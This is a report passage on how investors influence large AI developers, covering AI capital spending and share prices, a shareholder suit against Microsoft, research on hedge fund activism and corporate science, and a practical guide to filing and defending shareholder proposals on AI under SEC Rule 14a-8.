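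Meta's shares had fallen 7% a week earlier, after the company raised the bottom of its forecast range by $5 billion and declined to give a figure for 2027. Phillips saw the drop as a sign of growing concern about data centres, but weak profit may also have contributed. An $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all the US states had helped push profit almost 50% below what investors expected, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

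After-hours share price moves are a poor guide to investors' reactions, because few people trade then. Microsoft rose about 4% after hours on 28 October, when it reported that Azure had grown by 48%. It closed 0.2% down the following day, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

A falling share price has not reliably led companies to limit their spending either. Microsoft's fall in January was among the largest single-day losses of value by any company, but by July its forecast for capital spending in 2026 had reached $175 billion, well above the $140 billion or more that Fitzgerald had estimated at the start of the year. Microsoft trimmed the forecast to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Meta did cut back after its shares fell in October 2022, but its revenue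 was also falling then. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose by 26%, and Zuckerberg said in the published results, "Our investments are paying off" (Meta 2026).

### The shareholder suit against Microsoft

Some investors who lost money in January went to court. On 12 June 2026 the City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System, a Michigan pension fund, sued Microsoft, its chief executive Satya Nadella and its finance chief Amy Hood in federal court in Seattle. The fund seeks to represent investors in the company's shares between 1 May 2025 and 28 January 2026.

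The pension fund accuses Microsoft of inflating its share price by concealing that Azure's growth was slowing and that the company would have to spend heavily on AI infrastructure to keep up (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending*). The suit also alleges that Microsoft described its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI too favorably (Okemwa, 2026, *Investors say Microsoft inflated Copilot's success and OpenAI partnership*).

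To win, the fund must prove that Microsoft made false or misleading statements that mattered to investors, that the people responsible knew this or were reckless about it, and that the truth coming out caused the loss. US law also protects many forecasts that companies publish with proper warnings. Azure's recovery to 48% growth by the autumn doesn't disprove the claim, which depends on what executives knew and said in 2025, but it may help Microsoft argue that it was describing a temporary shortage of capacity.

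The case appears to be at an early stage, and no ruling on whether it can proceed has been reported. In suits of this kind, the court first appoints a lead plaintiff, who usually files a fuller complaint, and the company then asks the judge to dismiss it. The plaintiffs generally cannot demand internal documents until the judge denies that request. Many cases are dismissed or settled.

In the suit, the fund seeks compensation for investors who, it argues, paid too much for their Microsoft shares. It is not asking the company to spend less. Even if the fund won, Microsoft could build as many data centres as it liked, provided it was candid about the cost. If the threat of such suits changes anything, it will probably be how executives talk about demand and spending on calls with analysts.

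### What activist funds asked for in 2025 and 2026

Even where no founder controls the vote, the largest spenders are too big for most activists. A 1% stake in Microsoft would have cost some $32 billion after its fall in January. Funds have mostly gone to smaller technology companies instead. Their better-known campaigns of 2025 and early 2026 sort by main demand as follows:

- Sell the company or a unit. Jana Partners pushed for a sale of the cybersecurity company Rapid7 and settled for three board seats in March 2025. Engine Capital urged BlackLine, which makes accounting software, to sell itself later that year. In January 2026 Third Point pressed CoStar, a property data company, to get out of its costly home-listings business.
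- Return cash. Engine Capital nominated two directors at Lyft, the ride-hailing company, and withdrew them in May 2025 after Lyft raised its buyback programme to $750 million.
- Raise profit margins. Starboard Value campaigned for this at Autodesk, which makes design software. Autodesk announced in February 2025 that it would cut 9% of its staff, and added two directors in a settlement that April.
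- Adopt AI faster. Starboard also pressed Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin miner with access to a great deal of electricity, to turn its sites into data centres for AI. It wrote again in February 2026 to hurry the company along.

A sale was the most common demand in this group, but a handful of campaigns is too few to rank demands across the industry. None of these funds made lower AI spending its main demand. Autodesk said it would put more money into AI and cloud products as it cut jobs. In October 2025, shareholders of Core Scientific, which runs data centres, voted down a $9 billion sale to the AI cloud company CoreWeave. Two Seas Capital, a large shareholder, had led the opposition, arguing that the price was too low for a company with so much capacity to offer AI customers.

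None of the funds is on record as asking for more or less spending on AI safety either. Their campaigns provide little evidence of whether activists would seek cuts, because the companies they targeted do not train frontier models and have no large safety teams.

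## What hedge fund activism does to research and innovation

No published study appears to have measured how activist funds affect AI safety research. But economists have examined around two thousand campaigns at other American companies since 1994, and some of these economists also tracked the target companies' research. After a campaign, companies tend to file as many patents as before, or more, but publish less science. Safety research is more like published science than patents.

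### Lower research spending, more patents

Funds tend to target companies that have been doing badly, so a before-and-after comparison might mistake a recovery that would have happened anyway for an effect of activism. Many studies therefore use "difference-in-differences", which takes the change in an outcome at targeted companies and subtracts the change over the same years at similar companies that funds did not target. The remainder is the effect of activism, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

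Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, used this method on 553 companies that activists targeted between 1994 and 2007, all of which had filed patents and spent money on research and development (R&D) before the campaign. They paired each company with an untargeted one from the same industry and year that had a similar size, valuation, profitability and recent trend in profitability, and compared the five years before the campaign with the five years after.

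Relative to their pairs, the targets cut R&D by $11 million a year, about 20% of the sample's average. R&D as a share of assets barely changed, because the targets were also selling businesses and investing less in equipment. Yet they filed about 15% more patent applications, and each new patent received about 15% more citations from later patents, a common measure of a patent's importance. The increase in filings comes to less than one extra patent per company per year, because the average target had filed 1.27 patents in the year before the campaign and at least half had filed none.

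Brav and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to refocusing. Nearly all of it came from companies whose patents had been spread over many fields, and the additional patents were in the field where the company was already strongest. The targets also sold patents at almost twice the usual rate, especially those far from their main line of work. Citations to the sold patents had dropped by the year of the sale and recovered under the new owners, which suggests the buyers had more use for them.

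Inventors also moved more, with departures rising by about 6% and arrivals by about 9% relative to the matched companies. Inventors who stayed filed roughly one more patent each over three years than their counterparts elsewhere. Those who left also did better at their new employers, though that estimate is less certain. The data cover only inventors who filed patents both before and after the campaign, so they exclude anyone who lost a research job and never filed another patent.

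Two tests by Brav and colleagues suggest that funds do more than pick companies that are about to improve. In hostile campaigns, where managers resisted the fund and so presumably had other plans, the gains were of similar size. The second test covered 79 cases in which a fund with a large passive stake turned activist and switched from Schedule 13G to Schedule 13D. Patent applications rose by about 12% and citations by about 17% compared with companies where the funds stayed passive. The funds' stakes usually changed little at the switch, so skill at picking shares cannot easily account for the difference.

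A further test used the two- or three-year delay between applying for a patent and receiving it. Share prices reacted more favourably, by 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points, to patents that a company had applied for before the campaign and received after it, apparently because investors expected the company to make better use of them. Several of these estimates are only marginally significant, and a fund could still time its switch to coincide with an improvement it saw coming. Even so, the tests together make it fairly likely that activism caused some of the gain in patents.

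### Whether the targets gain in the long run

There is less agreement on whether activism is good for the company as a whole. Critics say that funds push up the share price by cutting investment and then sell before the damage shows. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) examined about 2,000 interventions from 1994 to 2007, followed the targets for five years, and did not find this pattern. In campaigns to limit investment, as in the others, share prices rose when a fund appeared and tended not to fall back later, even after the fund had sold its stake.

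In *The Wolf at the Door*, Coffee and Palia (2016) reviewed the existing research and judged it "decidedly mixed" on most questions. They were more definite about investment, concluding that activism appears to produce severe cuts in long-term spending, above all R&D, both at the targets and at other companies that fear becoming targets. If they are right about the other companies, difference-in-differences studies understate the effect, because their comparison companies have also cut spending.

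Much of the argument is about which companies to compare the targets with. *Activist Hedge Funds and the Corporation* (Cremers, Masconale and Sepe, 2017) argues that the targets in the Bebchuk study had been underperforming, and that their own managers and staff might have turned them around without a fund's involvement. In earlier work with two other economists, Cremers and Sepe used an extended version of the same data and matched each target to a similar company that no fund had yet approached. The targets gained less value than their matches, and the shortfall was greater at companies that invested more in R&D.

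Wachtell Lipton's *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value* (2015), a memo by one of the best-known critics of activist funds, quotes the most striking figures from that work. Three years after hostile campaigns, targets in the industries with the most productive workers had lost about 30% of their value relative to matched firms, compared with about 8% for hostile targets in other industries. Frontier labs would presumably belong in the first group, but these figures cover only hostile campaigns, which made up less than a quarter of the cases in the Brav study.

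Cremers and colleagues also suggest why activism might do harm. Shareholders cannot easily tell whether profits are low because of bad management or because a good investment has yet to pay off. Managers who expect shareholders to blame bad management will avoid such investments. An activist fund makes this more likely because it acts on disappointing results faster than other shareholders.

deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, found neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm in 1,964 interventions between 1994 and 2011. Earlier researchers had given every company the same weight when they averaged returns, which can mislead. Suppose a $20 million company rises by 50% and a $20 billion company falls by 1%. The equally weighted average is a gain of 24.5%, yet investors as a group have lost $190 million.

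DeHaan and colleagues found a gain of 5.9% over two years, adjusted for the performance of comparable shares, when they weighted every company equally. Most of the gain came from the smallest fifth of the targets, worth $22 million on average. The other four-fifths lost 1.6%, too little to distinguish from chance. When they weighted each company by its value, the overall long-run return did not differ significantly from zero.

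The choice of comparison companies also affected the findings on profits. Targets seemed to become more profitable when deHaan and colleagues matched them with companies that had the same return on assets before the campaign, but the improvement vanished once they also matched on whether that return had been rising or falling. Baker (2021), in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, likewise found no gain in operating performance relative to similar companies, although payouts to shareholders rose and investment fell. This criticism of the matching does not undermine the patent results, because Brav and colleagues also matched on the trend in profitability.

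Nearly all the lasting gains in the deHaan study went to shareholders of the 19% of targets that another company later bought. Those targets' shares beat comparable ones by 26.4% over two years. Hardly any buyer could afford one of the largest AI developers, and a founder with most of the votes can refuse any offer, so activists are unlikely to profit from a sale of Meta or Alphabet.

Studies of activism's effect on research spending conflict less than they seem to. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent change in R&D, but their sample included companies of every kind, many of which do little research. Brav and colleagues, who selected companies that do research, found that R&D spending fell in dollars but not as a share of assets. The dollar amount matters more to a research team, because a company that sells a fifth of its assets and dismisses a fifth of its researchers reports the same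 share as before.

### Published science

Unlike a patent, a journal article shares a company's knowledge without giving the company ownership of it. Elia Ferracuti, Kevin Standridge and Rahul Vashishtha summarise their study of corporate publishing in *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Over the five years after an activist campaign, targeted companies published 14–20% fewer articles relative to similar companies. The drop was steepest in high-impact journals, so the companies were not just cutting their weakest work.

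*How Hedge Fund Activism Leads Companies Away From Basic Research*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports on a sample of 639 campaigns at 487 companies over two decades. Both it and Duke Today's *The Activist Hedge Fund Effect* (2026) put the fall in publications at 20–30%, but the researchers' own range is lower and safer to use. Patent filings held roughly steady.

To check whether companies were still doing the science and had only stopped publishing it, the researchers looked at the drug industry, where they could see which compounds a company was developing and measure how closely each resembled existing drugs. After a campaign, drug companies pursued 31% fewer novel compounds and 133% more "me-too" drugs, which are chemically close to known drugs. The total amount of drug development did not change. The 133% increase is probably so large because the companies had few me-too drugs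 to begin with. Still, the shift suggests that the research itself had changed, at least in this industry.

The researchers' main example is DuPont, the chemical company whose laboratory invented nylon and Kevlar. In 2014 the activist fund Trian Partners criticised its research spending as poor value for shareholders. The chief executive later lost her job, and DuPont cut research heavily.

Activism can explain only part of companies' withdrawal from science. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* shows that listed American companies became less involved in scientific research from 1980 to 2006, while large companies patented more. Hedge fund activism began to grow rapidly only in the mid-1990s.

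The fall in publications is compatible with the rise in patents that Brav and colleagues found. A paper can help competitors as much as the company that paid for it, and basic research may take a decade to produce anything the company can sell. The activists in the Brav study held their shares for about two and a half years on average, so they had good reason to prefer patents.

### Jobs and social performance

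DesJardine and Durand (2020), in *Disentangling the effects of hedge fund activism*, found that targets' market value and profitability rose for a short time, while their cash flow from operations fell immediately and stayed low. The targets employed fewer people and spent less on R&D and equipment. Their corporate social performance, a broad measure of how a company treats its workers, its neighbours and the environment, declined. Baker also found a significant fall in employment.

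The result on social performance is relevant to AI safety because it concerns spending that mostly benefits people other than shareholders. But it is less reliable than a count of patents or staff, because ratings of social performance depend partly on what companies disclose. A company that dismisses the people who write its sustainability reports may score worse without doing more damage.

### Whether this applies to AI safety research

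If safety research costs money, yields few patents, and mostly benefits outsiders, it resembles the published science that shrank after activist campaigns, and managers under pressure from a fund would probably cut it.

A fund is unlikely to attack safety research directly, even though a lab has to pay the researchers and give them computing power that could otherwise train or run a product, and testing can delay a release. AI developers do not generally report safety spending separately, so outsiders can't see how much cutting it would save. The spending is also likely to be small beside the more than $100 billion a year that each of the largest companies spends on data centres and equipment. The greater risk is that a fund demands general savings and managers choose to cut the safety team, though the documented cuts to ethics teams at Meta and Microsoft apparently had other causes.

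Safety researchers mostly produce papers, tests and training methods rather than patents, but this matters less than how close their work is to a company's main business. The companies in the Brav study did more of the work that was close to their main business, and some safety research is very close to an AI developer's. Training models on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, made chatbots useful enough to sell. A lab that had to refocus might keep or expand such work and drop research into the risks of models that do not exist yet.

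The premise that outsiders get most of the benefit is the most important and the most disputed. Business customers pay for some kinds of safety. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if a stranger can trick the agent into transferring money. Safety work can also prevent lawsuits, which can be expensive, as Meta's $18 billion settlement with US states showed. A fund that cares only about profit should therefore want a lab to do any safety work that earns or saves more money than it costs.

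That reply covers much of the testing that labs do before a release, but it fails for the worst accidents because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. A safety programme that eliminated this risk would prevent expected damage of $10 billion a year, but it would save shareholders at most $1 billion of that. The reply is also weak for research that a lab publishes, since competitors can use the results without paying for them.

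Investors may undervalue even safety work that would pay for itself, for the reason Cremers and colleagues give. Its cost lowers this quarter's profit, but the accidents it prevents don't appear in the accounts. In the Fuqua article, Vashishtha advises companies that do basic research to have well-informed shareholders and a committed board in place before a hedge fund arrives. The same advice would suit a lab that wants to protect its safety research.

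Pressure from a fund could also improve safety research. Brav and colleagues note that managers sometimes overspend on research for their own prestige, and a safety team can have weak projects like any other. They could judge the cuts they studied by counting later patents and citations, but safety research has no comparably accepted measure of output. Managers who cut it would struggle to tell whether they had removed waste or something they needed.

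The premises therefore hold best for general, published research into severe risks, which customers do not ask for and which companies may never have to pay damages for neglecting. They are much weaker for testing that a customer or a judge might demand to see.

### How different the studied companies were

The average target in the Brav study was worth $632 million, and half the targets were worth less than about $222 million. Anthropic was worth around 3,000 times that average when it listed. No American company reached $1 trillion until 2018, years after the Brav and deHaan samples end, so neither sample includes a company close to the size of today's largest AI developers. Size matters because the long-run gains in the deHaan study came mostly from very small companies.

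The samples probably also contain few companies with a controlling founder, because funds have little leverage over such founders. Cremers and colleagues found that activists are less likely to target companies in states with stronger anti-takeover laws and companies with staggered boards, where shareholders elect only some of the directors each year. A founder's voting majority is better protection than either. Most of the managers in these studies could have lost their jobs if enough shareholders had sided with the fund, a risk that Zuckerberg did not face in 2022. Activism may well have a smaller effect on research at companies like his, but we can't tell from these studies how much smaller.

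## How to write and file a shareholder proposal on AI

An investor who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can use Rule 14a-8 to put a proposal about AI to its other shareholders. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule, but it was still in force in early December. On 1 December the shareholder advocate James McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, was still giving campaigners arguments to take to Congress.

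### Conditions and timetable

The text of the rule, the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, offers three ways to qualify. A filer must have held voting shares continuously, worth at least:

- $2,000 for three years,
- $15,000 for two years, or
- $25,000 for one year.

Only shares that can vote on the proposal count, so Alphabet's Class C shares, which have no votes, do not. Because of the holding periods, someone who first bought Anthropic shares when it listed on 19 November 2026 cannot file until 19 November 2027, and will then need $25,000 worth of them. Shareholders may file together, but each must qualify on their own holdings, as SEC guidance explains.

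Most investors hold their shares through a broker or bank, so the company has no record of what they own. They need a letter from the broker or bank confirming how much they own and how long they have held it continuously, up to the day they file. The filer must also promise in writing to keep the shares until the meeting, and offer specific times to discuss the proposal with the company 10 to 30 days after filing, though the company does not have to accept.

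Each person may file one proposal per meeting, whether for themselves or on someone else's behalf. The proposal and its supporting statement together may not exceed 500 words. The company must receive them at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement.

The table applies these rules to Alphabet's 2027 meeting, for a proposal that arrives on the last possible day. The dates from February onwards assume that Alphabet publishes its proxy statement on 24 April, as it did in 2026.

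| Step | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet receives the proposal | 120 days before the anniversary | 25 December 2026 |
| Filer is available to meet | 10–30 days after filing | 4–24 January 2027 |
| Alphabet points out defects | 14 days after receipt | 8 January |
| Filer corrects them | 14 days after notice | 22 January |
| Alphabet tells the SEC if it plans to leave the proposal out | 80 days before the proxy statement | about 3 February |
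| Alphabet sends the filer its reply | 30 days before the proxy statement | about 25 March |
| Alphabet publishes the proxy statement | | about 24 April |
| Shareholders vote | | early June |

A filer can correct an inadequate broker's letter or shorten a proposal that exceeds the 500-word limit, but cannot fix a late filing. Alphabet also accepts proposals under its bylaws from 5 February to 7 March 2027, but it does not have to include them in its proxy statement, so the shareholder would have to pay to canvass votes.

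Microsoft holds its annual shareholder meeting in December, so shareholders filing proposals start in summer. The investor briefing *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* dates one filing to 1 July 2025, five months before the vote.

### The company's reply and the filer's answer

The company may print its reasons for opposing a proposal directly below it, and the rule sets no word limit on them. A filer who thinks these reasons contain a false statement can complain to SEC staff but has no right to print an answer.

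Filers therefore write to other shareholders themselves. Asking investors to vote a certain way normally counts as soliciting proxies, which requires separate formal documents. People who argue for a vote without collecting anyone's proxy are exempt, but if they do so in writing and own more than $5 million of the company's shares, they must file the text with the SEC as a "notice of exempt solicitation". Smaller holders can file one voluntarily, as the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, did at Microsoft with its *Proxy Memorandum* (2025). The notice is public and has no length limit. In September the SEC proposed to stop accepting these notices altogether.

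A notice is most useful soon after the company publishes its reply, while investors are still deciding how to vote. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a point-by-point response to Alphabet's board, came out five days after the company mailed its proxy statement. Opponents of a proposal can also file notices. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), filed one against a Microsoft proposal in November 2025, according to the ADL.

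The filer or a representative must then present the proposal at the meeting, by video if the company allows it. If neither appears without good cause, or if the filer sells the shares before the meeting, the company can refuse all the filer's proposals for the next two calendar years.

Filers should also find out how the company counts votes. At Alphabet, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, even if the investor is sympathetic to the proposal. In *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023), Open MIC, a non-profit that supports shareholder campaigns, noted unusually high abstentions on some proposals at the large technology companies' 2023 meetings. It suspected that companies had been asking investors to abstain.

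### The main filers

Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, has asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation made with generative AI. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, raised the same issue at Alphabet in 2026. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, focuses mainly on workers. In 2024 its index funds asked Apple to report on how it uses AI in its business and to disclose any ethical guidelines.

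Trillium Asset Management, which specialises in sustainable investing, has focused on energy. In 2026, Trillium, the non-profit As You Sow and two faith-based investors filed proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet about AI's electricity use, according to *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026). Catholic congregations also file proposals on human rights, often with support from larger religious investors.

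Mainstream investors have joined some of these campaigns. SHARE, a Canadian association that files proposals for pension funds and other institutions, worked on its Alphabet proposal with Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA (SHARE, 2026). They wanted the board to be clearly accountable for AI.

The National Legal and Policy Center wants companies to disclose how they obtain and use data to train AI. It presented proposals on this at Microsoft's 2025 meeting and at Alphabet in 2026. At Microsoft, it cited copyright lawsuits and the company's relationship with OpenAI (National Legal and Policy Center, *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency*, 2025). Its Alphabet proposal complained that Google had ties to American intelligence agencies and had tracked people browsing in private mode.

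The three Alphabet proposals of 2026 on board oversight, misinformation and training data don't mention the catastrophic risks that worry many AI safety researchers, such as people losing control of a powerful model. Investors who care about those risks may have to draft their own proposal.

### Five kinds of request

The usual request is for **a report on a risk**. The National Legal and Policy Center asked Alphabet for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data improperly, what the company does to reduce them and how it measures success. Zevin Asset Management (2026) asked for a report on gaps in Alphabet's controls over customer and user data. A report costs the company little and leaves decisions to the board, so investors can support it before they decide what they think about the underlying problem. But a board can easily reply that the company already publishes enough, and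 a company that agrees to the request can produce a long report with little in it.

**A change to a committee's charter.** A charter sets out a board committee's responsibilities. Changing it costs the company almost nothing, and anyone can check whether the board has done it. But the change doesn't require the committee to decide anything differently, and the board can reverse it later.

The filer can ask for a **human rights assessment**, in which the company examines how its products affect people, usually by the standards of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots at Microsoft Corporation* contains a 2025 request about data centres in countries with poor human rights records. Because these standards already exist, the filer doesn't have to write its own. However, the company may not be able to see what its customers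 do, and the cases often involve wars and governments that divide shareholders.

**Asking for a policy or target** is the most direct way to change a company's conduct, but also the most open to the objection that shareholders are trying to run the business. Filers who want a policy often ask for a report instead. Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that technology companies should commit to building no new fossil fuel capacity for their data centres, but the energy proposals only asked companies to explain how they would meet their existing climate commitments. This was shrewd because it held the companies to targets they had set themselves.

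A proposal can ask for a new advisory body on AI. In 2024 Amazon's shareholders voted on a request for a committee of independent directors on AI. A new body can bring in expertise the board lacks, especially if it includes outsiders. But an outside panel has only the powers the company gives it. Google announced an external council on AI ethics in 2019 and dissolved it within two weeks, after employees objected to one of its members.

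### Example: oversight of AI at Alphabet

SHARE filed its 2026 proposal on behalf of the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. In it, SHARE asked Alphabet's board to amend the Audit Committee's charter so that the committee would formally oversee the responsible development and deployment of AI, including risks to human rights. The committee would also discuss important AI matters with the full board.

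SHARE's main argument concerned Alphabet's removal of civil and human rights oversight from its committee charters in October 2025. The charters had included it since 2020. The supporting statement quoted Alphabet's warnings that AI could expose it to lawsuits and regulators. It also named four companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, that had made a board committee responsible for AI.

Alphabet's board replied that all the directors oversee AI together and that three committees handle specific areas. The new Risk and Compliance Committee covers legal, policy and reputational risks, the Audit Committee covers finance and infrastructure, and the Compensation Committee covers AI talent. The board argued that broadly worded charters let the committees adapt as risks change. It added that its directors had deep technical expertise and that the company already published a yearly report on responsible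 AI.

SHARE pointed out in its notice that this was the first time since the change that Alphabet had explained who oversees AI. Shareholders had to file a proposal to find out, which supports SHARE's complaint about transparency. SHARE also argued that no one is clearly accountable when three committees share the work.

Some of SHARE's other evidence was weaker. It cited a Glass Lewis survey in which almost half of American investors wanted AI oversight written into a charter or similar document, so more than half did not choose that answer. It also relied on Alphabet's agreement to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance, but that agreement settled a shareholder suit about competition law.

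The board could easily object to the choice of committee because Alphabet had just moved legal and reputational risks out of the Audit Committee. SHARE's notice referred more loosely to "relevant" committees, but shareholders were voting on the printed text, and the proposal won under 4% of all votes. SHARE could have avoided the problem by asking the board to choose which committee to assign AI to.

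### Example: human rights due diligence at Microsoft

According to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page, shareholders will vote on 8 December 2026 on whether the company should report on its human rights due diligence, meaning its checks for harm linked to its business. The filers want to know how well these checks prevent, detect and address misuse of AI and cloud products by customers, including armed forces.

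The lead filer is a Catholic congregation, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, Eastern American Area. Another 55 shareholders joined it, and together they own over $300 million of Microsoft stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). A $300 million stake is about 0.01% of Microsoft. About 60 filers with $80 million made the same request in 2025, when it won more than 26% of the vote. Having many co-filers adds no legal weight, but it shows other investors that the concern is widely shared.

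The filers' best evidence is the difference between two reviews. In the first, Microsoft found no sign that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people. After journalists reported otherwise, a second review found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The filers conclude that Microsoft's own checks failed. They also complain that the company's June 2026 summary of the second review left out the methods and most of the specific findings.

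*Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (The National, 2025) reports that the board opposed the 2025 proposal because it considered another report unnecessary. The board said its due diligence programme followed UN and OECD standards and that outside parties had evaluated its effectiveness. A programme can follow those standards and still miss misuse, so citing them did not answer the filers. The outside evaluations would answer them only if they covered cases like the one the journalists found.

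Microsoft had a better defence in an earlier statement, when it said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. If so, more checks of the same kind might find nothing. But investors could still learn from a report on effectiveness how much customer use Microsoft cannot see.

A month before the 2025 vote, Microsoft announced in its *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025) stronger due diligence steps and a new portal for reviewing uses of its technology. Companies can make changes like these to persuade investors that a proposal is no longer needed. JLens and the ADL opposed the proposal because, they argued, its purpose was to target Israel.

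### Withdrawing in exchange for a commitment

Many proposals never reach a vote because the filer withdraws them after the company promises, usually in a letter, to do some of what the filer wants. The company avoids an embarrassing vote, and the filer gets a definite commitment instead of an advisory result that the board could ignore.

In August 2022 the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked Microsoft to report on whether its lobbying matched its stated principles on AI, human rights and racial justice. The sisters withdrew the proposal that November after Microsoft promised to disclose more about its political activity and how it fits the company's values, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). AI was only one of several subjects in the proposal, and Microsoft did not agree to change what it lobbied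 for.

Conservative filers make such deals too. In 2026, the National Legal and Policy Center asked Microsoft to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals and reached a settlement, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). Microsoft agreed to keep that right through 2027 even if the SEC rescinds its rule (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

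A filer who withdraws a proposal in exchange for a commitment gives up the chance to show how many investors agree, and may have no remedy for a broken promise except to file again the next year. A useful commitment therefore names a document, a date and someone responsible. Filers also need a company willing to talk. Open MIC said that neither Amazon nor Alphabet contacted anyone about the proposals it supported in 2023. Microsoft has more reason than Alphabet to avoid a vote because it has no controlling shareholder, but Amazon's silence shows that shareholder control doesn't fully explain which companies negotiate.

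### Common drafting mistakes

If a proposal is too prescriptive, the company may seek to exclude it for interfering in ordinary business, and investors who share the concern have a reason to vote against it. For example, a demand that no model be released without six months of outside testing would put shareholders in charge of the product schedule. An investor worried about the release of a dangerous model could instead ask the board to report on who can delay a release on safety grounds, what evidence they use and when the directors hear about it. Vancity's misinformation proposal similarly let the company choose its approach, suggesting several methods "at board and management's discretion".

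Other filers ask for something the company can say it has already done. Alphabet answered Vancity's request with a list that included its AI principles, technical reports on its models and more than 350 exercises in which staff tried to make its systems misbehave. A filer should read such material first and identify what is missing. The Microsoft filers, for example, accepted that the company had a due diligence programme and asked whether it worked.

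The third common mistake is to describe a harm to the public without explaining why it matters to shareholders. Filers can often quote the risk section of the company's annual report, which the board can hardly dispute. They can also cite lawsuits, fines or lost customers if the sums are large enough to matter. SHARE cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, but at its 2025 rate, Alphabet spends that much on data centres and other capital projects in less than seven hours. A filer concerned about a rare but severe accident should explain what it could cost the company, since past settlements will make the risk look small.

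## How proposals are kept off the ballot, and the plan to rescind Rule 14a-8

A company has to print a valid shareholder proposal unless one of thirteen grounds for exclusion in Rule 14a-8 applies. Until November 2025, most companies that wanted to exclude a proposal first asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which staff say they would not object if the company left the proposal out. Staff have since stopped writing these letters, and the SEC has proposed to abolish the rule.

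### Grounds for exclusion

In 2025 SEC staff allowed more exclusions for "ordinary business" than on any other ground, according to *Beyond the Pendulum* (Lewis and Foda, 2025), a review of that season's letters by two lawyers who work for filers. Under the test the SEC set out in 1998, a company can exclude a proposal about tasks such as hiring and firing, production decisions and the choice of suppliers, which are "so fundamental to management's ability to run a company" that shareholders cannot practically oversee them. A proposal about such a task can still go on the ballot if it raises a policy issue important enough to "transcend" ordinary business.

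Even then, the company can object that the proposal micromanages, meaning it probes too deeply into complex matters that shareholders are in no position to judge. Asking for a report doesn't avoid either objection, because since 1983 the SEC has looked at what the report would be about.

A company may also exclude a proposal that it has already "substantially implemented". The company need not have done exactly what the filer asks, as long as it has met the proposal's main aim. Large AI developers publish principles, safety frameworks and technical reports on their models, so they can use this ground against a general request for a report on AI risk.

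Low support can keep a proposal off the ballot for years. A company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as one that shareholders voted on in the past five calendar years, if the latest vote took place within the past three and support was below a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of times shareholders have voted on the subject. SEC staff have measured support by counting only votes for and against, not abstentions.

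| Votes on the subject in the past five years | Support needed at the latest vote | Class A support this would take at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 15% |
| Two | 15% | 44% |
| Three or more | 25% | 74% |

The last column assumes the same turnout as at Meta's 2026 meeting, with every Class B share voting against. Because founders' votes count, a proposal at Meta could be supported by two-fifths of the outside shareholders twice and still be barred.

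SHARE's 2026 proposal on Alphabet's Audit Committee won less than 4%, so Alphabet can exclude similar proposals from its next three annual meetings. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). A proposal with that result can be filed once more, but after a second vote at the same level the company could exclude it. The human rights proposal at Microsoft won more than 26% in 2025, enough to clear every resubmission threshold.

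### The Apple and Disney decisions

On 3 January 2024 SEC staff refused to let Apple and Disney exclude AI proposals filed by the AFL-CIO's index funds, Tonkovic (2024) reported. The funds asked both companies for a report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines, and also asked Disney about its board's role in overseeing AI, according to ESG Dive.

Apple had asked for a no-action letter 72 days earlier. In correspondence that the SEC (2024) published, Apple's lawyers wrote that AI was integral to virtually every Apple product, from Siri to fall detection, so the report could cover almost anything the company did. They also argued that managers should choose a company's technology, citing a 2014 letter in which staff let the utility PG&E exclude a proposal to offer customers analogue electricity meters instead of "smart" ones. They pointed out that staff had also let companies exclude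 proposals about ethical business practices in general, and that the AFL-CIO's supporting statement mentioned managing workers, which was on the SEC's list of ordinary business. Finally, they called the request micromanagement because answering it would take so much information.

SEC staff rejected the company's arguments in two sentences, writing that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company". They gave no reasons, so later filers could cite only the outcome.

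Staff Legal Bulletin 14L, the guidance in force from 2021 until early 2025, probably explains the result. Under it, staff asked whether a proposal raised an issue with a broad impact on society. The effect of AI on jobs and discrimination easily met that test.
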